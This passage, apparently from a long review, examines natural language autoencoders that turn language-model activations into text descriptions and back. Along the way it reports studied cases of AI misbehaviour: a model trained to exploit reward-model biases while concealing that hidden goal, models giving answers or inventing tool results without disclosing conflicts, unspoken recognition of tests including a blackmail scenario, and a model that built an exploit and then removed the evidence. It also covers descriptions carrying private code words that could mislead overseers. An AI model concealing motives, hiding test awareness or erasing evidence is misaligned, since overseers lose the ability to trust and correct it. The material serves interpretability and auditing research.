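A reconstructor that ignored the description and always returned the mean activation would have an FVE of 0, and a perfect reconstructor would have an FVE of 1. If activations have an average squared distance of 0.50 from their mean and reconstructions have an average squared error of 0.15, FVE is 1 − 0.15 ÷ 0.50 = 0.70.

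This measure weights information by how far it moves the activation, regardless of how much it affects behaviour. If a suspicion accounted for 1% of the variance, leaving it out of every description would lower FVE by about 0.01, even if it determined what the model did next.

### Training on summaries, then on reconstruction

Plain copies of the target are a poor starting point for the verbalizer and reconstructor, because the verbalizer has never received a later layer's activation at its input and responds with nonsense. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore first train both models on summaries. They truncate texts at random points and record the target's activation at the last token. Claude Opus 4.5 reads the same truncated text and writes a summary listing the four or five features that a language model would most need to predict what comes next. The verbalizer learns to produce this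 summary from the activation, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activation from the summary.

One of these texts, about a political purge in Korea in 1519, broke off at "Annals of the Jos". The summary noted that the next text had to complete the dynasty's name, Joseon, and that the text was a formal historical chronicle. Opus 4.5 had no access to the activation, so its summary was an informed guess about what a model might be tracking. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that their instructions steer the summaries and introduce unknown biases.

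FVE is typically 0.3 to 0.4 after this stage. Training then continues on activations without any summaries, repeating three steps:

1. The verbalizer samples a group of descriptions for each activation.
2. The reconstructor rebuilds the activation from each description, and an update to its weights reduces the error.
3. Reinforcement learning makes the descriptions that led to smaller errors more likely.

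The verbalizer's reward is −log |h − ĥ|, so halving the error raises the reward by the same amount whether the error was large or small. A penalty discourages the verbalizer from moving far from the word probabilities it had after the first stage. In early experiments without that stage, the text in some runs became garbled while FVE kept rising. The descriptions are readable because of the summaries and the penalty, since reducing the reconstruction error doesn't by itself reward readable text.

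By the end of training, the NLAs reached an FVE of 0.6 to 0.8. Each doubling of the number of training steps raises FVE by about the same amount. For Gemma 3 27B, going from 0.38 to 0.71 took a day and a half on 16 GPUs. The method doesn't depend on Anthropic's own models. Chalnev independently developed a very similar method, and *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) applies the Anthropic recipe to Qwen3-8B.

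### What the reconstructor relies on

Since the two models train together, they could develop a private code in which odd wording stands for part of the activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for this by rewriting the descriptions before passing them to the reconstructor. Paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their points or translating them into French lowered FVE only slightly, and the drop didn't grow during training. Condensing them to two or three sentences lowered FVE a lot, but condensing also removes information.

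These tests make a code based on exact wording unlikely, but they are less suited to finding a code based on false statements. For example, if the verbalizer regularly named a certain king to indicate Korean history in general, the name would survive paraphrase and translation, and the reconstructor could still use it. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) reports false wording of this kind in a synthetic setting.

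The verbalizer might also copy the input text, which would make reconstruction easy. The descriptions sometimes quote the text, but they can't reproduce all of it because they have fewer than 500 tokens and the training texts are longer.

The descriptions became more useful for predicting known facts as training went on. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used five tests of information they expected the activation to contain, such as a user's occupation when the text hinted at it. Scores rose with FVE for all three Claude models, though some gains were small. On a classification test, the score of the NLA for Opus 4.6 rose from 83% to 86%. The researchers note that a language model given the full input would probably do well on all five tests. The tests can therefore be used to compare stages of training, but not to establish that the descriptions contain privileged information.

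### Checking claims against the text

The descriptions also contain invented details. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a short account of the same work, shows a description that attributes the words "Wearing my white jacket" to a text that doesn't contain them. To study such errors, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran the NLA for Opus 4.6 on ordinary texts. Claude Haiku 4.5 extracted the claims that can be checked against the text, then judged how specific each one was and whether the text supported it. Haiku 4.5 sometimes misclassified claims, though the researchers consider it generally reliable.

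The descriptions were right about general themes more often than about details. A description might correctly identify Korean historical records as the subject but then name a source that the text didn't mention, the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*. Most false claims were related to the text, like this one. Whether such a claim is false can be hard to judge. *Joseon Wangjo Sillok* is the Korean title of the *Annals of the Joseon Dynasty*, so if a text mentioned the annals only in English, one judge might accept the claim and another might reject it.

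Claims that recurred across descriptions were also more often true. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues produced descriptions for the last ten tokens of each text and counted how many of the earlier descriptions contained each claim made at the final token. They now treat repetition as a sign of reliability when they read descriptions, but repetition isn't independent confirmation. The ten activations come from almost the same text, and the same verbalizer, with the same biases, describes them all. Agreement among a model's sampled answers has the same weakness. Themes also have more chances to recur than details do, so repeated claims may be true more often partly because they are more general.

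The reconstructor offers another possible check, because deleting a claim that describes something in the activation should make the reconstruction worse. On average, deleting true claims worsened the reconstruction more than deleting false ones, and deleting false claims related to the text worsened it more than deleting unrelated ones. A related false claim may help because it still identifies the right subject, as when a claim names the wrong Korean chronicle but correctly indicates that the text is about Korean history. Both trends were noisy in individual texts, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call the reconstructor only a weak verifier of single claims.

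The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat as FVE rose, while the quality of the writing declined. The flat rate suggests that better reconstruction doesn't require more accurate descriptions. It also makes it less likely that the second stage of training causes the false claims, which may instead come from the first stage or from the verbalizer's original training as an ordinary language model. In either case, more second-stage training doesn't seem likely to reduce them.

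All of these results concern claims about the input text, because only those can be checked. A reader can check whether a text mentions a white jacket, but not whether the target model was "weighing both options" when it read a certain token. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues apply the same rules of thumb to claims about the model's thinking, which assumes that the rules also work there. If a verbalizer tended to attribute suspicion to any model reading a contrived scenario, it would repeat that general claim at many tokens, and the claim would pass both tests even if it were false.

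### Evidence from other methods

Evidence from outside the NLA can still support claims about the model's processing. In one test, a user gave Opus 4.6 an arithmetic problem whose answer was 491 and asked it to use a code tool, which the researchers had rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The NLA's descriptions suggested that the model had worked out 491 before calling the tool and later went back to that answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues then used attribution graphs, which estimate how much each internal feature contributes to an output. A feature for numbers ending in 91 was active while the model read the problem, and it outweighed one for numbers ending in 92 at the tool's output.

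The descriptions also mentioned deception, but only at the token where the model gave its answer. The researchers interpret this as a sign that the model had registered the discrepancy, not that it was planning to deceive. The attribution graphs support the account of where 491 came from, but they don't establish what the mention of deception meant.

A harder test used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with a hidden motive. Its training included documents about an invented Oxford study that listed 52 biases of reward models, the systems that score a model's replies during training. Further training taught it to exploit 47 of these biases, for instance by adding chocolate to recipes, and to conceal this. Auditing agents had to discover the motive behind the odd behaviour. According to Anthropic, agents with an NLA but no access to the training data succeeded in 12% to 15% of attempts, compared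 with less than 3% for agents without an NLA.

The NLA's own training texts didn't include the documents about Oxford, but its descriptions sometimes named the study even when the prompt was as general as "What is your hidden goal?" The verbalizer can't have recovered the name from that prompt, which doesn't mention Oxford. But the verbalizer started as a copy of the altered Haiku, so it had already learned the documents. As in the experiments with invented people, the fact may have come from the verbalizer's knowledge and not from the activation. Giving the same verbalizer activations from an unaltered Haiku 3.5 would help distinguish the two. The source may not matter to an auditor who only wants to find the motive, but it matters to a reader who wants to know what the target represented at that token.

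The choice of layer also mattered. The successful NLA used a layer just before the middle of the model, where earlier work had found a feature for reward-model bias. NLAs for a layer two thirds of the way through mentioned individual biases but not the general idea of reward-model bias. Without that earlier work, an investigator could have picked the wrong layer.

### Changing a description to change a rhyme

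The reconstructor turns text into activations, so an experimenter can edit a description and see whether the edit changes the target's behaviour. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had Opus 4.6 complete a rhyming couplet whose first line says a man saw a carrot and "had to grab it". The model usually ended the second line with "starving rabbit". The description at the line break already mentioned a rabbit several times.

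The researchers replaced "rabbit" with "mouse", "habit" with "house" and "carrot" with "cheese" throughout the description. They passed the original and edited versions through the reconstructor and took the difference:

Δ = reconstruction from edited description − reconstruction from original

They then added this direction to the target's real activation at the line break, at the layer the NLA was trained on:

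new h = h + α × |h| × (Δ ÷ |Δ|)

At a strength α of 0.5 or more, "rabbit" disappeared from the completions, and the most common endings became "mouse" and "house", which appeared about equally often. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues put the success rate at roughly half. Some of the other completions were odd, such as one comparing the man's hunger to "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

The experiment shows that the reconstructor can turn a change in wording into a direction that affects the target's output in a related way. It is weaker evidence that the original description was true. Subtracting one version from the other largely cancels what they share, including the invented lines of verse in this description, so the result supports at most the words that the researchers changed. Even for those words, the direction comes from two pieces of text, so someone who had never seen the activation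 might get a similar direction by writing one passage about a rabbit and another about a mouse. The direction may also make the words "mouse" and "house" more likely without replacing any plan, because the edited description contains both.

A stricter version replaces the whole activation with the reconstruction from the edited description, so the reconstruction has to supply everything the model needs at that point. This didn't change the rhyme in Opus 4.6, but it did in Claude Haiku 3.5, with an NLA for the layer where earlier research had found the planning. In Opus 4.6, the plan may matter most at another layer or be spread over several tokens, or the reconstruction may have been too inaccurate.

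In another experiment, a user asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, while the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even ones. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in five descriptions of the activation at the end of the formula, averaged the resulting directions, and added the average to the activation at that token. Although the edited words didn't include the expected output, odd numbers became more common than with a random direction, and every reply was still a number.

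This is better evidence that the description had identified something the model used, because the word "penalty" doesn't favour odd numbers. But the direction might have made the model disregard the formula and do what the user asked, without making it treat even numbers as penalised. Asking for any whole number would help separate these explanations. The model should choose odd numbers if it treated even ones as penalised, but return to its usual mix of odd and even numbers if it only disregarded the formula. The behaviour also changed with the size of the reward in the formula, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

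### Signs that a model has recognised a test

Developers test how models behave in staged situations, and the results are hard to interpret if a model treats a test differently from real use. A model sometimes writes that a situation looks like a test, but the absence of such remarks is poor evidence that it hasn't noticed. In *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Montoya, Haskins and Adams trained coding models to use a certain notation more often in apparent tests. After the researchers removed every detected mention of testing from the reasoning, one model still used the notation 7 percentage points more often in tests, and a smaller model used it 65 points more often.

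Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used the NLA to look for such unspoken awareness in Opus 4.6. In one of Anthropic's tests, the model learns that an engineer who intends to replace it is having an affair, which it could use to blackmail him. In one transcript, the model didn't blackmail him, and its reasoning never mentioned a test. But a description of one of its activations included the words "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

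To measure how common this was, the researchers picked 50 random tokens from the model's replies in each transcript and produced a description for each. A language model graded every description, and the researchers counted a transcript as aware if at least one description received a positive grade. Two of the researchers graded 186 descriptions by hand and agreed with the language model on 97% of them. A separate grader checked whether the model under study had mentioned a test in its own words.

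The researchers applied the measure to seven tests of alignment and nine of capability, and to 50 transcripts of real work with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, for comparison. It detected awareness of being tested in two of the transcripts (4%), both of which were conversations about designing evaluations. Measured awareness was above 5% on ten of the 16 tests, and on seven of those ten the model never mentioned being tested. Anthropic reports awareness rates of 16% on a test of destructive actions in coding and 26% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems, compared with less than 1% in ordinary conversations on claude.ai.

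With two positives in 50 transcripts, the true rate for Claude Code could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.5% to 14%, so a test just above the 5% line may not differ from real use. The 26% for SWE-bench is much harder to explain by chance.

It may still not measure what the word "awareness" suggests. The grader counted phrases such as "consistent with swebench task format" and "GPQA-style question" (GPQA is a set of difficult science questions), but Claude could recognise a benchmark question without believing that it is being tested. The verbalizer is also a copy of Claude and may have its own information about these benchmarks. If an activation indicates only a certain kind of programming problem, the verbalizer could add the benchmark's name, just as other verbalizers supplied Pakistan for Mohammad Aziz.

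### Moving the measure up and down

Nobody can observe whether the model takes its situation to be a test, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked whether measured awareness changes when the prompts look less like tests. One check is the comparison between tests and real use. For another, they rewrote the prompts of 11 tests to sound more natural. A multiple-choice chemistry question, for example, became a message from someone who had just made a compound in the laboratory. Measured awareness fell or stayed the same on all 11, although several of the differences could be due to chance. A verbalizer that responded only to the format of exam questions would produce the same result, because the rewriting removes that format.

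Steering is more informative because it does not change the prompt. The researchers computed a direction by taking the difference between activations for a prompt stating that the model was being tested and those for a matched control prompt. On six tests, adding the direction raised measured awareness and subtracting it lowered it, even where the model's replies never mentioned testing. The increase might have been expected, since a verbalizer can often name a concept that has just been inserted. But the decrease suggests that the descriptions also depend on a state that was present without steering, though ruling out a general disturbance would require a comparison with a random direction.

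These results are evidence that the measure responds to something in the model related to testing. Models released after Opus 4.6 seem to have the same tendency. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, rates of evaluation awareness are significant and "not always verbalized".

### What a measured 20% means

Measured awareness of 20% means that in 20% of transcripts, at least one of 50 descriptions received a positive grade. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues warn that this doesn't mean the model believes it is in a test 20% of the time. The same figure could come from a strong belief in a fifth of the transcripts or from a faint suspicion in all of them that only occasionally appears in a description. The measure also doesn't record how strongly a description expresses the suspicion.

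The number of tokens has a large effect on the share of transcripts that count as aware, as the number of attempts did for Patchscopes. The table gives what that share would be if each description independently had a small chance of a positive grade.

| Chance per description | 10 tokens | 50 tokens | 200 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 5% | 18% |
| 0.6% | 6% | 26% | 70% |

In practice, positive grades probably cluster in certain transcripts, which would make the figure rise more slowly. But the researchers, who call the rule arbitrary, could still have gotten very different percentages from the same transcripts if they had chosen 10 or 200 tokens.

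The table also implies that if the grader wrongly accepted one description in 1,000, about 5% of transcripts would count as aware. A hand check of 186 descriptions would probably not reveal an error that rare. The low figure for claude.ai shows that such errors are very uncommon in ordinary conversations, but they could be more common in test transcripts, where descriptions often mention exams, questions and benchmarks.

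The measure can also be too low. On the blackmail test, the model mentioned being tested more often than the NLA detected awareness. The remarks took up a small part of replies that were thousands of tokens long, so 50 random tokens usually missed them. But descriptions of tokens right next to the remarks didn't express awareness either, a problem that sampling more tokens wouldn't fix. A description that shows no suspicion is therefore weak evidence that the model didn't suspect a test.

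The measure can't be calibrated because there are no cases in which someone knows how strongly the model takes its situation to be a test. Stated confidence in an answer doesn't have this problem, because the answer eventually proves right or wrong. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore recommend using measured awareness only to compare tests or conditions. These comparisons need the same number of tokens, the same grader and replies of similar length, since a brief remark is easier to miss in a long reply.

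A simpler method would be to show the model the finished transcript and ask whether it came from a test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues prefer the NLA because a model that rereads the whole transcript can combine clues that it hadn't combined while replying, and because a deceptive model might not answer honestly. They speculate that the verbalizer is less likely to add inferences because it sees only one activation, but they also note that, as a full language model, it could infer things that the activation doesn't contain.

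## Does rebuilding an activation show that its description is true?

An NLA's training rewards a description when the reconstructor can rebuild the activation from it. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, object that a description can pass this test because it identifies the right activation, but still be wrong about what the activation does.

A code word is the simplest case of a false description that allows good reconstruction. Suppose a verbalizer writes "Tuesday" whenever the target is about to refuse a request, and at no other time. The reconstructor can learn to turn "Tuesday" into the typical activation before a refusal, so the reconstruction will be good. But the word doesn't describe a refusal, and a reader who took it literally would think the target was processing something about the calendar.

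A description in ordinary English can have the same fault. Šekrst and Geld imagine one with two parts: the activation occurs with words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and the model is deciding to soften bad news. The reconstructor may need only the first part. If so, one could delete the second, or replace it with the false claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class, without changing the score. If the second part does affect the reconstruction, it earns reward for moving the vector closer to the target, whether or not it is true.

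Šekrst and Geld compare reconstruction scores with a test that can refute an explanation. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude Haiku 3.5 for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, and suspected that an internal feature for Texas led to the answer "Austin". When they replaced that feature with one for California, the model answered "Sacramento". If the explanation had been wrong, the answer would probably not have changed in this way. A reconstruction score offers no such test. "The state where Dallas is" and "the Lone Star State" both identify Texas, but only the first indicates how the model got from Dallas to Austin.

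The objection is also consistent with the deletion experiment by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, in which false claims related to the text helped the reconstruction more than unrelated ones.

### Finding the right activation among many

*Cycle Consistent Activation Oracles* (Chalnev, 2026) reported early signs of the problem. Its descriptions were often plausible, but they lost much of the information and were usually guesses about the surrounding text. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) cites a 95.7% success rate for matching Chalnev's descriptions to the right activation among 1,000 candidates, but notes that linear probes were better at classifying the same activations.

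Picking one item from 1,000 takes only about ten bits of information, because ten independent yes-or-no facts can distinguish 2¹⁰ = 1,024 cases. A description that is right about the topic, language and kind of text may supply enough information to pick out the right item, even if every name and detail in it is wrong.

Denamganaï frames the objection as a difference between training and oversight. Training compares each reconstruction ĥ only with the original activation h. It never compares a true description of h with a false one, but an overseer has to decide which of several competing descriptions of h is true.

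To test how well an NLA supports this second task, Denamganaï used a released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B and activations from 40 conversations. The reconstructor R stood in for the overseer and scored each account c by

score(c) = cos(R(c), h)

The overseer has an unrealistic advantage because it can compare an account with the real activation, which a human reader can't do. The NLA's own description beat descriptions of other conversations in all 320 comparisons. Denamganaï then had another language model make one claim false and leave the rest almost unchanged, for instance by replacing "trademark" with "copyright". The original beat the altered version in only 60.2% of comparisons, with a 95% interval of 47% to 73%, which includes the chance rate of 50%. The altered descriptions could still be matched to their own activation among 40 in 95% of cases, as often as the originals.

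The angles between the vectors explain why. The reconstruction is already about 22 degrees away from the true activation. Changing one word moves the reconstruction by 1.6 degrees, almost at right angles to that error, so the error grows only to about 22.06 degrees.

| Change to the description | Average increase in error |
|---|---|
| One claim made false | 0.06° |
| Light paraphrase, all claims kept | 1.78° |
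| Description of another conversation instead | 23.86° |

A true description in different words therefore loses more of its score than a false one in nearly the same words.

The 60.2% may understate how well the reconstructor separates true claims from false ones, because Denamganaï assumes that the NLA's original description is true. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) used a language model to check descriptions from a released NLA for the same model, and it judged 92.6% of the claims to be unsupported or contradicted by the text. If half of the claims that Denamganaï altered were already false, and the original won half of those comparisons, it would have won about 70% of the comparisons in which its claim was true. Even so, a single word would still have very little effect on the score.

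### The influence of the first training texts

If reconstruction doesn't favour true descriptions, the content of the descriptions should depend heavily on the summaries used in the first stage of training. According to Denamganaï, Zhang and Turner tested this with Qwen2.5-7B. They trained one NLA on ordinary summaries and another on summaries full of implausible claims, with the rest of the training unchanged. A language model then judged how many claims were plausible, given the conversation and general knowledge.

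| First-stage texts | Plausible claims before second stage | Plausible claims at the end | FVE at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 21% | 7.6% | 0.70 |
| Implausible | 0.08% | 0.7% | 0.68 |

The two NLAs rebuilt activations almost equally well, although one made plausible claims about ten times as often as the other. The second stage slightly increased the share of plausible claims in the bad descriptions but removed most of them from the better ones. This is strong evidence against using FVE as a measure of truth, even if the judge made some mistakes.

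In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto looked for individual claims that affect the reconstruction. He used a scale on which 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect reconstruction:

score = (cos(h, ĥ) − chance level) ÷ (1 − chance level)

On ordinary web texts, a released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B scored 0.84. Replacing a specific claim with a false alternative lowered the score by more than 0.05 for only 2.1% of 1,517 claims. That share is a lower bound, because a control detected a topic known to be in the activation only 28% of the time. If the main test missed claims at the same rate, the true share would still be only about 7.5%. Paraphrasing a whole description left the score at 0.75, while masking its content words reduced it to 0.04. The score therefore seems to depend on the description's general subject rather than its details.

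Dingeto also found real examples like "Tuesday". He trained small language models on stories made from templates, so he knew every fact in them, and then trained NLAs on these models. In one story, Mia was in a forest with a compass, but the NLA's description put her at a market with a mirror. Replacing "mirror" with another word lowered the score by 0.11, so the reconstructor relied on the false word. False wording of this kind appeared in all five ordinary training runs. A separately trained reconstructor relied on it far less, which indicates that its meaning was shared only by the verbalizer and reconstructor that had trained together.

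The released NLA doesn't seem to depend much on a private vocabulary. When Denamganaï had an outside model reword the NLA's descriptions, the typical reconstruction moved only 2.1% of the way towards the reconstruction for another conversation. The NLA's false details probably survive because they hardly affect the score, not because the reconstructor uses them as a code.

### Rewarding the whole distribution

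Lek and colleagues try to improve descriptions by changing what the reconstructor predicts. An ordinary reconstructor produces a single activation, although a description usually fits many. Their method, Flow-NLA, rewards a description according to the whole distribution of activations it fits.

Suppose that an activation is a single number. One description means that the number is either −1 or +1, with equal probability. Another means that it follows a bell curve centred on 0 with a standard deviation of 1. Both distributions have a mean of 0, so the best single guess in each case is 0, with an average squared error of 1. The first description is more informative because it leaves only two possible values, but both get the same score under ordinary reconstruction.

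Now give the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation x as well:

y = 0.8x + 0.6 × noise

If x is 1 and the noise is 0, then y is 0.8. With the bell curve, the best estimate of x is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. With the two-point description, it is tanh(0.8 × 0.8 ÷ 0.36) = 0.94, because a value near 0.8 almost certainly came from x = +1. The more informative description now gives a better estimate and earns a higher reward.

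For activation vectors scaled to length 1, Lek and colleagues show that the lowest possible average error of a single guess is

2 − 2|μ|

where μ is the mean of the activations that fit the description. Any detail that leaves μ unchanged therefore can't improve this error. Flow-NLA instead has the reconstructor estimate the noise, and adds up its errors over many noise levels:

reward = −½ ∫ average of |noise − estimated noise|² dλ

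Here λ is the logarithm of the signal-to-noise ratio and runs from −8 (almost all noise) to 8 (almost all signal). This reward is a lower bound on the log-probability of the activation given the description, up to a term that is the same for every description of that activation.

Lek and colleagues trained both kinds of NLA on three open models. One language-model judge used only the descriptions to answer questions about the source texts, such as their topic or tense. Another checked the descriptions' claims against the texts, and a third counted defects in the writing.

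| Target and reward | Questions answered correctly | Unsupported or contradicted claims | Writing defects per description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, ordinary | 79.7% | 83.7% | 1.63 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Flow-NLA | 80.3% | 71.9% | 0.99 |
| Gemma 3 12B, ordinary | 84.2% | 77.8% | 1.38 |
| Gemma 3 12B, Flow-NLA | 83.8% | 60.8% | 0.89 |
| Apertus 1.5 8B, ordinary | 77.5% | 81.3% | 1.50 |
| Apertus 1.5 8B, Flow-NLA | 78.4% | 72.8% | 0.75 |

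With the ordinary reward, false claims and writing defects became more common as FVE rose, although Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had found a roughly flat rate of false claims in their own NLAs. Flow-NLA largely prevented both increases, but at least 60% of the claims in its descriptions were still unsupported or false. It also wasn't better on every measure of usefulness. For Apertus, the score for predicting whether the model would answer, refuse or ask for clarification fell from 73.6 to 69.6.

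Flow-NLA lowers the error rate but doesn't resolve the objection. The verbalizer could still write "Tuesday" before every refusal, and the reconstructor could learn the whole distribution of activations that goes with that word. There is a mathematical reason for the new reward to favour more informative descriptions, but not for those descriptions to contain fewer false claims. Lek and colleagues acknowledge that the reward doesn't guarantee that descriptions are supported by the text or faithful to the model's mechanism, and their judge skipped claims about hidden computation.

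### Training the target so that claims can be checked

Dingeto changes the target model instead of the NLA. His method, RECAP, adds small linear classifiers to the target during training. They read the activation at a chosen layer and predict facts selected in advance, such as which of 64 words occurred in the preceding text. The target then minimises

language-modelling loss + w × classifier loss

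where w sets how much the classifiers count. This encourages the target to keep the selected facts in a form that a linear probe can read. After training, a new probe checks what the NLA claims about those facts.

On the template stories, new NLAs for RECAP-trained targets stated the selected facts correctly almost every time, and no code words appeared. The results were weaker for Pythia-160M, a small model already trained on ordinary text. Only 44% of the selected words that the verbalizer named were in the text, compared with 6% without RECAP. The new probe, however, ranked true claims above false ones with an AUROC of 0.96, compared with 0.82 without RECAP. The increase in language-modelling loss was too small to distinguish from zero.

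Dingeto then simulated an adversary who replaced a true word in the description with a false one chosen to keep the reconstruction score high. This avoided about 87% of the drop in score that a random false word caused. The probe reads the activation, which editing the description can't change. It still separated true words from false ones with an AUROC of 0.95, while a probe on the ordinary model fell to 0.51.

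Of the three repairs, RECAP comes closest to answering the objection, because the probe can show that a claim is false even when the description reconstructs the activation well. But it works only for facts selected in advance. RECAP gave no advantage on other words, where its AUROC was 0.66 and the ordinary model's was 0.70. The benefit also faded quickly when Dingeto continued training without the classifiers, so a developer would have to keep using them during later training.

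RECAP also needs correct labels. These are easy to get for words in a text, but an auditor could check claims about those words by reading the text. Nobody has reliable labels for a hidden motive in a model under investigation. Even with labels, the probe would show only what the activation contains. When Dingeto replaced activations that contained the selected facts, the model's behaviour barely changed. RECAP can therefore refute the claim that "compass" is present, but it can't test whether the model is using the compass to decide what happens next.

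### Testing descriptions on auditing tasks

A few claims about what a model is doing can be checked against its behaviour. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing tested this by showing Qwen3-8B 30 multiple-choice questions with the right option marked, followed by one with a wrong option marked. The wrong mark had influenced Qwen if it chose the marked option but answered correctly without the mark, and hadn't if it gave the same wrong answer both times. A judge then used an NLA description to estimate whether the mark had influenced the model.

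This test addresses claims about why the model answered as it did, the kind that Šekrst and Geld consider untested. Scores rose early in training, but neither further training nor any of Bazzani and Mossing's changes to the NLA improved them. The activations may contain little information about how the model would have answered without the hint. Bazzani and Mossing cite Karvonen and colleagues, who similarly found that NLAs and other activation-based tools were no better than the transcript alone for predicting whether a change to the prompt would change a model's behaviour.

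In another test, the model had to retrieve information with a broken tool, and Bazzani and Mossing kept the cases in which it invented a result without admitting it. A judge checked the descriptions for signs that the model had registered that the result was invented. Results varied too much between training runs to compare NLAs, though the judge wrongly flagged only about 1% of descriptions from honest transcripts.

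They also tested whether descriptions reveal things the model can't or won't report when asked: the age group of a blog's author, the period of a book, and the native language of an essay's writer. Qwen answered more accurately from NLA descriptions than from the original text under almost all of 32 wordings of the question. The descriptions were useful, but the verbalizer may have worked out the answers instead of the target. The text did contain the clues, since Claude Opus 4.8 did much better from the text alone.

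To reduce false claims, Bazzani and Mossing trained NLAs for 500 steps in the usual way and then for 50 more with an added reward. Opus 4.8 gave each description an accuracy score s from 1 to 9, and the training added

0.0213 × (s − 5) ÷ 4

to the reconstruction reward. Claims about the text became substantially more accurate, and the only clear loss was in detecting concepts that the researchers had injected. When they used a penalty for false claims throughout training, the descriptions became vague. The text in one example mentioned Cornell gift cards. The ordinary NLA invented events at Berkeley and Loyola Chicago, while the heavily supervised one referred to a "likely university setting", which is safer but less informative.

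This repair also only lowers the error rate. The judge's instructions give no reward or penalty for claims about the model's inner state that can't be checked. The verbalizer's descriptions could therefore become more accurate about Cornell and still include made-up motives for the model. A reader might even trust those motives more because the rest of the description was right.

Longer training didn't solve the problem either. All the main scores improved during the first 100 steps. After that, reconstruction kept improving and the NLAs got better at revealing secret words and injected concepts, but they got worse at identifying a book's period or the method behind an answer to a mathematics problem. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that the descriptions may lose details that contribute little to reconstruction and gain ones that contribute more, even if the lost details were more useful to an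 auditor. A developer who stops training when FVE levels off may therefore miss the best stopping point for a particular audit.

### Descriptions as hypotheses

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using descriptions to suggest hypotheses and confirming these by other methods. They never claimed that reconstruction proves a description true. Šekrst and Geld accept this recommendation for ordinary behaviour, but argue that it fails where auditors most need it. Nobody can observe whether a deployed model believes it is being tested or has a hidden goal, so there may be no independent way to confirm the hypothesis.

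Their argument is strongest for claims about motives and beliefs. Bazzani and Mossing describe an audit in which an early version of Claude Mythos Preview created an exploit and then removed the evidence. NLA descriptions presented the removal as an attempt to avoid detection. The actions are on record, but the descriptions alone can't establish the motive. Similarly, Šekrst and Geld point out that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues could have found the same changes in measured test awareness if the state represented only that the prompt looked artificial.

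The objection has less force when a hypothesis leads to evidence that anyone can inspect. The descriptions that mentioned Russian led researchers to faulty training examples, and those examples would have been faulty whether or not the descriptions were true. Some claims about a model's beliefs also have testable consequences. If a model believes it is in a test, its behaviour should depend on evidence about whether the situation is real, even when the format stays the same. If it responds only to artificial wording, real requests with that wording should produce the same behaviour. Such tests can rule out some alternative explanations, though they can't reveal a belief directly.

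Šekrst and Geld propose a low-effort test of claims about what a state does. The tester edits the claim and steers the target with the resulting change in the reconstruction, as Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did with the rhyme. If the edit doesn't change the reconstruction, the score doesn't support the claim. If it does, the target's behaviour provides further evidence, but with the same weakness as in the rhyme experiment. The steering direction comes from the edited words, so it may work even if the original claim was false.

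A stricter test would start from the target's real activation and compare several descriptions that reconstruct it equally well but give different accounts of what it does. For the activation that occurs with "sorry" and "unfortunately", one description might be that the model is softening bad news, and another that it is estimating the reader's social class. The experimenter would write down the result expected under each description, then remove the described state from the activation. If the first description is right, the bad news should become blunter, but the model should adjust to the reader's social class as before.
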